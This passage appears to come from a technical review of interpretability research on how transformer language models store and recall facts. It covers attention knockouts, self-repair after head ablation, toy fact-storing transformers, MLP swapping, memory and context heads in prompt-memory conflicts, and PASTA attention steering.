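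In those two types, the late layers at the last position also attended much less to the name after the block. Restoring their original attention to it brought back almost all the correct names. A block in one place can therefore cause errors by changing attention patterns elsewhere. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in layers 5 and 6 alone also greatly improved exact copying, so leakage may need only a layer or two. These names were in the prompt, though, and stored facts may move at different depths.

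Knockouts also don't identify what passes through a connection, as *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* points out, and they can miss information spread thinly over many connections. If the last position depends on "Needle", it could be receiving "Seattle", a set of attributes or only the building's name. The attributes rate and the extraction rate help narrow this down, but both are approximations because they read intermediate states as if they were final ones.

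### Compensation after a head is removed

Later layers can also make up for a component that researchers have removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount as

compensation = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

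In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this for factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. Compensation was strongest when they did this to middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less.

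Rushing and Nanda found that several model families compensate for the removal of a single head, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Normalisation may have caused 30% of it. Before computing the logits, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, so removing one contribution can amplify the others.

Researchers disagree about the rest. One possibility is that the model has backup heads that take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three main heads that supply "Mary" reduced its lead over "John" by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. To find such heads, they calculated

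growth = effect of removing a head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Ranking heads by growth separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.67, because a dormant backup looks much like an irrelevant head until the main heads are gone.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to take over. They had four models judge whether factual statements were true, and gradually weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. The contribution of most later components they examined followed a straight line:

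contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is removed, and a and γ are constants for each component. Suppose a is 0 and γ is −2. The component then lowers the right verdict's score by 2 in the intact model and has no effect on it once the signal is removed. Removing the signal therefore appears to trigger a repair that adds 2 to the score, but the component has only stopped counteracting the signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 reliably counteracted it in this way.

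A backup head gives the model another route to the stored fact and may contain a second copy of it. A counterweight normally suppresses the answer, so it can help restore the answer just by weakening, without another route or copy. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured both sources of compensation after removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL. Of the 0.97 logits restored, 0.32 came from weakened counterweights and 0.51 came from the remaining heads and MLP layers. The 0.51 could include more counterweights as well as true backups, so the figures don't settle the dispute.

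The drops in Geva and colleagues' knockouts measure what the model lost after any compensation by later layers, so they may understate how much it normally relies on the blocked connections. Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by removing only a component's direct contribution to the logits, so later layers could not compensate. On prompts asking for a country, this raised the model's loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) by 250% for subject heads and 710% for relation heads. However, this method misses whatever a head contributes by changing the input to later layers.

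## Small transformers built to show which parts can store facts

Researchers who block or remove parts of a large language model can only infer where it stores a fact. In a small transformer, they can control this by setting the weights by hand or by training only some parts. These experiments show where a transformer can store facts, though a large model may store them differently.

### Three facts in one matrix

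Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which returns a stored vector when it receives the matching key. To store the Space Needle's city, they would take the outer product of the two vectors, seattle needleᵀ. This is a matrix that turns any input x into the seattle vector multiplied by needle · x, the overlap between x and the needle vector. A memory for three facts is the sum of three outer products:

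W = seattle needleᵀ + paris eiffelᵀ + rome colosseumᵀ

Suppose that every vector has length 1, that the vectors for the cities don't overlap, and that any two buildings' vectors overlap by 0.2. Then

W needle = seattle + 0.2 paris + 0.2 rome

Seattle scores 1 and the other cities score 0.2, so the memory gives the right answer. The three facts share the entries of W, and no entry has to store only the Space Needle fact.

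If none of the vectors overlapped, a matrix with d rows and d columns could store only d facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random vectors, the capacity grows almost in proportion to the matrix's d² entries. The rough reason is that two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by only about 1/√d, with either sign. Each additional fact therefore changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. Because the signs vary, N facts together change it by only about √N/d, which stays small while N is well below d². The exact result includes logarithmic factors and assumes that no two keys share an answer.

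An MLP layer can also store a number of facts nearly proportional to its parameter count. In the proof, the layer's non-linear function roughly raises each overlap to a power. With a power of 3, an overlap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.008, so the facts interfere with one another much less.

### Storing facts in value matrices or in the MLP layer

A factual question usually names a subject and a relation. Nichani and colleagues therefore studied a one-layer transformer whose prompts contain one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant ones. With S subjects and R relations, it must store S × R facts. They prove that it can answer every question correctly whether the facts are stored in its attention matrices or in its MLP layer.

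In the attention-only version, which has no MLP layer, each head's query and key matrices make it attend to particular subject and relation tokens. Its value and output matrices turn a subject into the sum of all its answers, and a relation into the sum of all the answers it allows. "Space Needle" might contribute "Seattle" and "1962", the year it opened, while "city" contributes "Seattle", "Paris" and "Rome". Only "Seattle" appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia adds subject and relation contributions in a similar way.

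In the version with an MLP layer, the value and output matrices only pass on what they receive. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP layer maps each sum to its answer.

With S subjects and R relations, the part that stores the facts needs a number of parameters that grows nearly in proportion to S × R. Both versions also need enough attention capacity to pick out the subject and relation, and that amount grows with S + R. For 1,000 subjects and 50 relations, there are 50,000 facts to store but only 1,050 tokens to recognise.

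Trained models behaved much as the proofs predict. Across models of different shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew linearly with its total number of parameters. On a set of 1,024 facts, extra attention parameters could make up for missing MLP parameters, and vice versa, as long as attention stayed above its minimum size. Nichani and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use both its attention and MLP parameters to store facts at the same time.

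These results show what is possible with random token vectors, but not how a large model divides facts among its parts. They do make it less surprising that some attention heads in real models map subjects to attributes.

### Training with attention or MLP layers frozen

Another approach is to freeze part of a transformer at its random starting values and see how much the rest can learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style models to memorise 262,144 random pairs, each linking a key to one of 512 numbers. They compared a standard model with three variants:

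- With frozen queries and keys, attention patterns still respond to the prompt, but training cannot adjust the matrices that produce them.
- With random fixed attention, each head mixes positions in the same random proportions for every prompt.
- With frozen MLP layers, the model can still train its attention and its token vectors.

Recording one of 512 equally likely numbers takes 9 bits, so they measured storage as

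bits per parameter = 9 × 262,144 × accuracy / number of trained parameters

They also tested whether the models could find information in the prompt. The prompt listed up to 30 key-value pairs, and the model had to give the value for one of the keys.

| Model | Memorised pairs | Bits per trained parameter | Pairs found in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Queries and keys frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
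| Random fixed attention | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |
| MLP layers frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |

Freezing the MLP layers did the most damage to recall of memorised pairs but didn't affect recall of pairs in the prompt. Random fixed attention left two-thirds of the memorised pairs intact but almost eliminated the ability to look up pairs in the prompt. This is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different parts of a transformer.

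Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention and MLP layers work together to memorise. Freezing the queries and keys removed only about 8% of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. If each parameter had held its own share of the pairs, bits per parameter would have stayed near 2.98. The true loss may be larger, since the standard model scored 100% and might have had room for more pairs.

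Freezing the queries and keys may have reduced memorisation even if they would not have stored the missing pairs themselves. Trained attention might give the MLP layers inputs that are easier to tell apart, which would let them store more. The model with frozen MLP layers still reached 19% accuracy, or about 50,000 pairs. This is far above the 0.2% expected from guessing, but some of these pairs may be stored in the trained token vectors. In another memorisation experiment, the standard model again reached 100% accuracy, and so did the models with frozen queries and keys or random fixed attention. Trained attention patterns therefore seem to matter for memorisation mainly when a model is near its capacity.

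### Swapping the MLP layer for one with other facts

Freezing a component shows how much a transformer can learn to store without changing that component. To test whether a component supplies the answers, researchers can replace it with one that stores different facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* does this with a one-layer transformer trained around a frozen MLP layer that stores one set of facts. The researchers then swap in an MLP layer that stores another set and test, without further training, whether the transformer gives the new answers. They call its accuracy on the new set *fact-adaptive accuracy*.

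This accuracy exceeded 99%, but only after the researchers had made four changes to the usual design:

- The transformer and the MLP layer used the same token vectors.
- They removed the residual connections, which normally carry a hidden state past a layer.
- They froze the normalisation step before the MLP layer.
- They set the attention head's value and output matrices to the identity, so that these matrices changed nothing.

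With identity matrices, the head can only average the vectors of tokens in the prompt, and without residual connections everything has to pass through the MLP layer. This design pushes the facts into the MLP layer. It proves that the same attention can be reused with different facts, but ordinary training might not separate attention from fact storage so cleanly.

Garcia and colleagues used swapping to edit facts. They trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, each expressed in 16 wordings. Every title and every author was a single token. An auxiliary component beside the fact-storing MLP layer could learn the sentence templates. To assign new authors to some books, they trained a new MLP layer on the complete revised list and swapped it in, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged.

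The edit score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the changed facts, accuracy on rewordings of them, and accuracy on the facts that should stay the same. With 10% of the facts changed, MLP swapping scored 0.999 and raised perplexity on the other words, a measure of how poorly the model predicts them, by only 2%. AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to leave other facts undisturbed, scored 0.550. ROME inserted 83% of the new authors, but the model then gave the right author for only 0.1% of the unchanged books.

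The methods were not compared on equal terms, because the new MLP layer learned from the whole list of facts, while the other methods modified the old layer using one wording per changed fact. The relevant evidence about where facts are stored comes from comparing the same transformer before and after the swap. Its attention weights were identical, and its answers matched the facts in whichever MLP layer it had.

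Garcia and colleagues also tried an unsuccessful version in which they trained an MLP layer only to rank the right author first, rather than to match the author's vector closely. The layer got every fact right when tested alone but only about 90% right inside the transformer, so roughly a tenth of the facts were stored in the layer but did not reliably reach the answer.

They also measured how many facts a transformer could handle if it only had to answer the set it had trained on, with no swap. With the same number of parameters, it handled about two to eight times as many facts as in the swapping test. They suggest that the attention parameters were helping to store the facts. Part of the increase may come from lowering the pass mark from 100% to 99%, but the result fits the trade-off that Nichani and colleagues found.

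### Storing facts in the token vectors

The swapping experiments and Nichani and colleagues' proofs kept the token vectors fixed. When training can change those vectors, they may store the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Attention in these models gave equal weight to every position.

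The models learned the facts for all 16 relations with 128 numbers per token when the vectors were trainable, but needed 512 when the vectors were frozen at random values. Training turned each subject's vector into a sum of its answers, one for each relation, and the MLP layer selected the answer to the relation in the prompt. In theory, the required vector length grows only with R log N, where N is the number of subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that attention can select the answer without an MLP layer, using one head per relation.

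They then reversed the MLP swap by freezing the trained MLP layer, drawing an entirely new set of facts and writing the new answers into the subjects' vectors. The frozen layer gave many of the new answers correctly without retraining, so it had learned how to select an answer rather than which answer belonged to each subject.

When the vectors were too small to hold everything, about 80% of the wrong answers were the right subject's answers for a different relation. In the Space Needle example, the model might answer "1962" when asked for the city. The fact about the city could still be in the vector, mixed with other facts that the MLP layer had failed to filter out.

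Large models don't seem to keep all their facts in the initial token vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five pretrained models to read a subject's attributes from its hidden states. When the subject was a person, the average score was 0.44 before the first layer and 0.69 at the best layer. A score of 1 would mean the right answer always ranked first. The best layers were usually 50% to 80% of the way through the network, which is more consistent with fact lookup in the layers before them than with storage of every fact in the initial vectors.

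### How attention affects what a model learns

Changing attention while a finished model runs leaves its stored facts intact, but during training attention influences which facts the weights acquire. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using an eight-layer transformer and invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each test biography used wordings the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

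The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which attribute values were common overall. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that has no information about any individual. After the plateau, it began to learn who was born where. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

To test whether attention was responsible for the delay, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model at different points in its training. They trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those from one of the saved copies. When that copy came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. It still had to learn the facts, but it could start almost at once.

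By contrast, attention patterns saved very early in training, at 500 and 1,000 steps, were significantly worse than those from an untrained model. At that stage, the model paid little attention to names and attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "native of". These words help it guess a plausible birthplace, but not the birthplace of a particular person.

The formula for a head's output helps to explain the result. The output is Σₜ αₜvₜ, so the correction that training sends back to the value vₜ is scaled by the attention weight αₜ. If a head gives a name a weight of 0.01, the value at that position receives a hundredth of the correction it would receive with a weight of 1. The MLP layers that process the name then receive little training signal through that head. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to names grew during the plateau, as this explanation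 predicts.

Nichani and colleagues had found a similar delay in a simplified transformer. They proved that, when there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns to answer from the relation alone. For example, if asked for the capital of France, it would learn to name some country's capital before it learned to answer Paris.

These experiments therefore differ from the attention swaps of 2019 and from blocking attention in a trained model. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, two models trained on the same data but with different attention patterns can store different amounts of knowledge. Restoring a model's normal attention afterwards would not undo the difference, because it is in the weights.

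### Adding attention to a memory that already exists

Training attention has a different effect when the facts are already in place. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, began with a one-layer transformer whose frozen MLP layer already stored facts as sets of subject, relation and answer. Given any two members of a set, the layer could supply the third. They then trained attention to use these facts in prompts such as

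Jack ⇒ Boston, Alice ⇒ New York, Bob ⇒ ?

The prompt doesn't name the relation, so the model has to infer from its stored facts that Jack and Alice were born in these cities, and then retrieve Bob's birthplace, Chicago. Attention first combines the subjects and answers in the examples, and the MLP layer returns the relation that links them. The model then writes this relation down, attention combines it with "Bob", and the MLP layer returns "Chicago".

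For the mathematical analysis, Huang and colleagues allowed training to change only the part of attention that depends on a token's position. Only 13 numbers mattered, and they were the same whatever names and cities appeared in the prompt, so they could not store anything about Jack or Boston. In theory, the model still reached at least 99% accuracy after training, and the number of examples needed grew very slowly with the number of stored facts. In experiments, eight examples were often enough for high accuracy. Similar attention patterns also appeared when the MLP layer had learned its facts through training instead of having them built in.

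Here, permanently changing attention greatly improves the model's answers without adding a fact. If researchers had tested the model only on these prompts, before and after training, they might have concluded that it had learned where Bob was born.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, wrote new components directly into a larger model with 12 layers and the architecture of GPT-2 small. The simplest edit added an association the model lacked by rewriting one spare unit in an MLP layer. A unit is a key and a value, in the sense used for MLP memories, and Oskin calculated both from the model's existing weights without further training. The edit moved the intended word from 578th place to first and increased the model's loss on other text by only a quarter of one percent.

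How much of an edit survived depended on its layer. A vector written before the second layer kept about 10% of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third kept up to 80%. As with ROME edits, a successful edit shows that a fact can be stored in a given place, but not that the model would otherwise have stored it there.

Oskin then made an edit depend on the earlier text by installing an attention head that marks a chosen token and an MLP unit, two layers above, that responds to the mark. The edit takes effect only if the chosen token has already appeared in the prompt. Otherwise, the MLP unit is still in the weights, but nothing activates it.

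## Turning single heads up or down when memory and prompt disagree

A prompt can contradict a fact that a model has stored. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, the model can recall "Warsaw" or copy "London". Researchers have used such prompts to find attention heads that favour one answer or the other, and have then strengthened, weakened or removed those heads.

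Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with the capitals of other countries. They counted an answer as memorised if it contained the true capital and as in-context if it contained the false one. The outcome depended partly on how well the model had learned the fact. Pythia and GPT-2 models gave the true capital more often for countries that appear frequently in training text, and larger models gave it more often than smaller ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds a similar tendency in five models, including Llama and Gemini. When the prompt openly conflicts with memory, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowers the odds of following the prompt by 31% to 40%.

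### How far one head pushes each answer

The final hidden state is a sum of contributions, so Yu and colleagues could calculate how far each head directly pushes the model towards either city:

d = (rW) · u(Warsaw) − (rW) · u(London)

Here r is the head's mixture of values at the last position, and W is the head's output matrix. The vectors u come from the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. A positive d favours the memorised answer.

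Yu and colleagues calculated d for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. Heads that consistently favoured the true capital are called *memory heads*, and heads that favoured the false one are called *in-context heads* (context heads in later work). They then tried scaling the leading candidates and kept the most effective head of each kind. The memory head they chose was head 7 in layer 15.

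To scale a head, they multiplied its values by a number α. With attention weights aₜ and values vₜ, the head then writes

Σₜ aₜ(αvₜ)W = α Σₜ aₜvₜW

Turning a head up or down changes its output but not its own attention pattern. Heads in later layers may attend differently because their input has changed.

The best multiplier for the memory head was −0.7, which reverses the sign of the head's output rather than just reducing it. Suppose the head normally adds 2 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 0.5 to that of "London", giving Warsaw a lead of 1.5. With α = −0.7, it adds −1.4 and −0.35, giving London a lead of 1.05. The head now also counteracts any support for Warsaw, the true capital, from other heads.

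### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Across all 62,992 prompts, reversing this one head raised the share of in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. For the other 31% of prompts, the model had originally given neither capital, often because it just repeated the country's name. At least 17 of the 60 percentage points gained must have come from these prompts, since flipping every memorised answer would have added only 43.

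The intervention also changed the wording of the answers. Before it, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name. Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the false capital. The model had largely switched to repeating the prompt's sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest that weakening the head makes the model attend more to the prompt, but they did not test this.

Promoting the memorised answer was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised that answer's share only to about 50%, and weakening the in-context head also had little effect. Yu and colleagues point out that if MLP layers hold the facts, adjusting attention alone may not be enough.

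Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found the same asymmetry in *To Copy or Not to Copy* by adding a vector to the hidden states at the false word instead of scaling a head. The vector was the average difference between prompts in which the false word was irrelevant to the question and prompts in which it seemed to be the answer. A multiplier of −3 was enough to induce copying, but restoring recall required a multiplier of 30 and made the text less fluent. With the multiplier at 30, two models of about two billion parameters gave the true answer to 66% and 74% of questions in one test set, up from almost none. A third, smaller model reached only 25%.

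Yu and colleagues' memory head also seems specialised in geography. Many of the words its value and output matrices promote most strongly are geographical, such as "Italy", "Naples" and "Brazil". When the researchers applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of fact, both memorised and in-context answers became less common and invalid ones more common. Scaling a second head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on answers about capitals, but its weights showed no such clear theme.

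### Removing a group of heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed whole groups of heads and had more success in shifting the model's answers both toward memory and toward the prompt. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, so the true answer was available in every case.

They first used attention knockout to see where GPT-2 XL gets each answer. When the model was answering from memory, blocking the last position from attending to the false city made the true capital more probable. Blocking its attention to the country's name in the false statement made the true capital less probable. The false statement therefore also helped the model recall the true capital, because it named the country.

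To choose heads, they used path patching, which measures one head's effect while holding the other heads fixed. For context heads, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run it again with a placeholder in place of the false city, and record the outputs.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with every head held at its output from the first run, except for one head, which receives its output from the second.

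If the false city's lead over the true one shrinks in the third run, the head had been contributing to that lead. For memory heads, the placeholder replaces the country instead. To get the answer they wanted, Jin and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of the heads that worked most strongly against it. Removing about 5% of the heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, usually worked well. The table shows the percentage of questions about capitals that each model answered from memory or from the prompt.

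| Model | Memory: before | Memory: after promoting it | Prompt: before | Prompt: after promoting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60.6 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of eight models | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |

So it isn't always hard to make a model answer from memory. Jin and colleagues did it by removing heads that favoured the competing answer, whereas Yu and colleagues mainly tried to amplify a head that favoured the true one. The number of heads each team changed may also explain part of the difference in their results.

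Jin and colleagues call the heads universal because heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected other questions, though less strongly. On questions about which country a city is in, removing those heads raised the average share of memorised answers from about 37% to 55%. The researchers did not test how removing so many heads affects a model's other abilities.

### Heads that suppress copying

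A head can also make the true answer more likely without carrying any information about it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 continued with the false word in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two of its heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against the false word. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple".

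Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the false word by five, in two heads of GPT-2 and three of Pythia. The share of true answers rose from 4% in GPT-2 and 30% in Pythia to about 50% in both. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they changed entries in the attention pattern itself, but they did so after the softmax and left the other weights alone. A weight of 0.4 therefore becomes 2, and the total exceeds one. The head can then produce an output that no ordinary attention pattern could.

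Two groups repeated these experiments and found that the increase in true answers overstates how much the model recalls. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that even without the false sentence, GPT-2 gave the true word as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original statements. Many subjects also contain the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, separated these subjects from the rest. When they multiplied the attention weights by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject contained it and 23% of the time when it did not. In the second group, 45% of the answers were neither the true word nor the false one, so weakening the false word removed a competitor but often did not lead the model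 to produce the fact.

Campregher and colleagues also replaced the false statement with a true one. At a multiplier of ten, the share of true answers fell below 70% in both models, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also". Strengthening heads that suppressed only false words should not have caused this drop, so these heads seem to suppress copying in general. Random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 had little effect at moderate strengths, so the choice of heads mattered there.

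The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false word. Either disabling it or strengthening two opposing heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The relevant heads may be more spread out in this model, or the measure of direct contributions may miss them.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads have fixed roles, as the terms "memory head" and "context head" suggest. They used a collection of prompts now known as ParaConflict, which covers capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and company founders and headquarters. Each question comes alone, after one false sentence, or after a coherent paragraph supporting the same false claim.

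In Gemma-2B, they removed heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the prompt's answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal raised it most in the single-sentence condition:

| Head | Change after one false sentence | Change after a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

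All four heads suppressed the false answer after a single sentence claiming it was true, but the last two promoted it after a paragraph making the same claim. Campregher and colleagues found a similar reversal between topics. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over all questions was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

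Another problem is that removing many heads can work less well than removing a few. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal made the memorised answer more probable after a false paragraph. The answer's probability was 0.03 in the unchanged model, 0.12 after removing the top head, 0.24 after removing the top three, and 0.14 after removing the top ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a head that was harmful in the original model may be useful once earlier heads are gone.

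They show how this can happen in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The second head's matrices store facts and can also copy a word from the prompt, but copying needs information from the first head. In the intact model, copying dominates, so both heads look like context heads. Removing the first head stops the second from copying, so it recalls the stored fact instead. Removing the second head as well eliminates that recall. They also prove, for a simplified version, that ordinary training can produce a head that does both.

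Li and colleagues' remedy is to run the model twice. They select heads that help, or at least do no harm, in all three conditions. They save those heads' outputs from an unmodified first run and add scaled copies during a second, so the size of each adjustment doesn't depend on how the others have changed the model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applies this and other methods to models that have stored two conflicting facts, and finds that targeting individual heads works better than targeting whole layers.

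### The wording of the question

A model's preference for memory or prompt can also change without any intervention on its heads. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the 2023 capitals experiment on 31 models and added the other ParaConflict topics. Larger models still tended to rely more on memory, but how often a country appears in text had a clear effect in only 17 models and none in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Further training after the initial phase reduced memorised answers by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised them by 21 in the instruction-trained version of Ministral-3.

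The wording of the question mattered far more. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0% of cases after the usual false statement and question, but in 95% when the question was replaced with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Dotsinski and colleagues had found a smaller effect in GPT-2. Asking a question instead of repeating the false sentence's wording raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as changing the two heads did.

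Even irrelevant text could change the answer. Placing a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered that share in several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. Much of a head's apparent role may therefore depend on the template used to choose it.

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the questions without a false statement, which shows whether a model has a memorized answer to suppress. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so their failure to give the true author after a false statement is not evidence of how they resolve conflicts between memory and prompt. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters usually answered correctly, so the false statements did conflict with their memory.

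### When the suppressed answer returns

If Pythia answers "London" with its memory head reversed, setting α back to 1 restores "Warsaw" on the same prompt. This shows that reversing the head didn't erase the fact, but not where the model stores it. The same is true of any change made only while a model runs.

A suppressed answer can return while the false claim is still in the prompt. After a false paragraph, Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B each gave the true answer in 0.2% of cases, averaged over the six ParaConflict topics. With Li and colleagues' two-run method, they gave it in 73.4% and 83.0%. Without any false claim or intervention, the figures were 78.1% and 82.5%, so the method recovered nearly everything the models could normally recall. Li and colleagues had chosen the heads using only questions about capitals, yet the models also recovered book authors and company founders. The intervention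 couldn't have supplied those names, so they must have come from the models' weights. The jump from 0% to 95% in Qwen3-14B supports the same conclusion, because only the wording changed there.

This is strong evidence that the false statement had blocked access to the facts, and it is consistent with rerouting. It is weaker evidence about whether the memory heads themselves store facts. Yu and colleagues' head might only help select or carry the capital, or it might store some country-capital pairs in its own matrices, as some extraction heads in Pythia and GPT-2 seem to. The dual-purpose head in Li and colleagues' two-layer model does store the facts.

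Researchers could narrow this down by setting α to zero, which silences the memory head, and asking for Poland's capital without mentioning London. If the model still answered "Warsaw", the head could not be the only place that holds the fact or the only route to it. If the model no longer gave that answer, researchers would still have to compare the hidden states before and after the head to tell whether it stores the fact or passes it along.

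## Pointing a model at chosen parts of its prompt

A user may want a model to give more weight to part of a prompt, such as an instruction at the end of a long document or a sentence that corrects an outdated fact. Attention steering changes how strongly a model attends to chosen words while it runs. The user chooses which passage to emphasise, whereas researchers who scale memory heads choose which answer to favour.

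*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced post-hoc attention steering (PASTA), which later methods are usually compared with. The researchers wanted an equivalent of bold type. Putting asterisks around the important words worked badly in the models of the time. When the researchers did this to an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the share of valid answers from LLaMA-7B fell from 60% to 19%.

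### Scaling down everything else

PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by a small number α, usually 0.01. It then divides all the weights by their new total C, so that they sum to one again:

new weight = A / C for a marked token, and αA / C for any other token

Suppose the prompt is "Previously, the Space Needle is in Seattle. Currently, the Space Needle is in Paris. The Space Needle is in", and the user marks the second sentence. One head at the last position might change as follows:

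| Tokens | Original weight | After scaling | After dividing by 0.208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Other unmarked tokens | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| "Paris" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.721 |
| Other marked tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.240 |

The marked sentence's share of attention rises from 20% to 96%. "Paris" still has three times the weight of the other marked tokens, because multiplication preserves the proportions within each group. Zhang and colleagues advise against setting α to zero, which would stop the head from attending to the rest of the prompt.

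They steer only some heads, which they find by trial. They took 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, steered each head on its own, and ranked the heads by the resulting performance. They then kept the heads that ranked high on all four tasks. This left 25, 53 or 86 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads, depending on how far down the rankings they looked. Steering all the heads at once made the model worse at the JSON task than no steering.

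The table shows the percentage of successes on each task, with the prompt alone and with PASTA.

| Task | LLaMA-7B: prompt | LLaMA-7B: PASTA | GPT-J: prompt | GPT-J: PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in valid JSON | 60.0 | 96.6 | 28.8 | 91.5 |
| Give the right occupation in that JSON | 54.9 | 85.1 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Change "she" and "he" to "they" | 71.8 | 96.4 | 39.9 | 93.0 |
| Name a person's occupation from a biography | 87.4 | 95.3 | 72.8 | 95.0 |
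| Prefer a new fact to an old one (CounterFact) | 58.5 | 99.6 | 42.1 | 98.6 |

In the first three rows, the user marks the instruction, and in the last two, the user marks a sentence that contains the answer. LLaMA-7B averaged 67% across all its measures with the prompt alone, 73% with three worked examples added, and 95% with PASTA. It still averaged 86% when Zhang and colleagues chose the heads without using the task they were testing.

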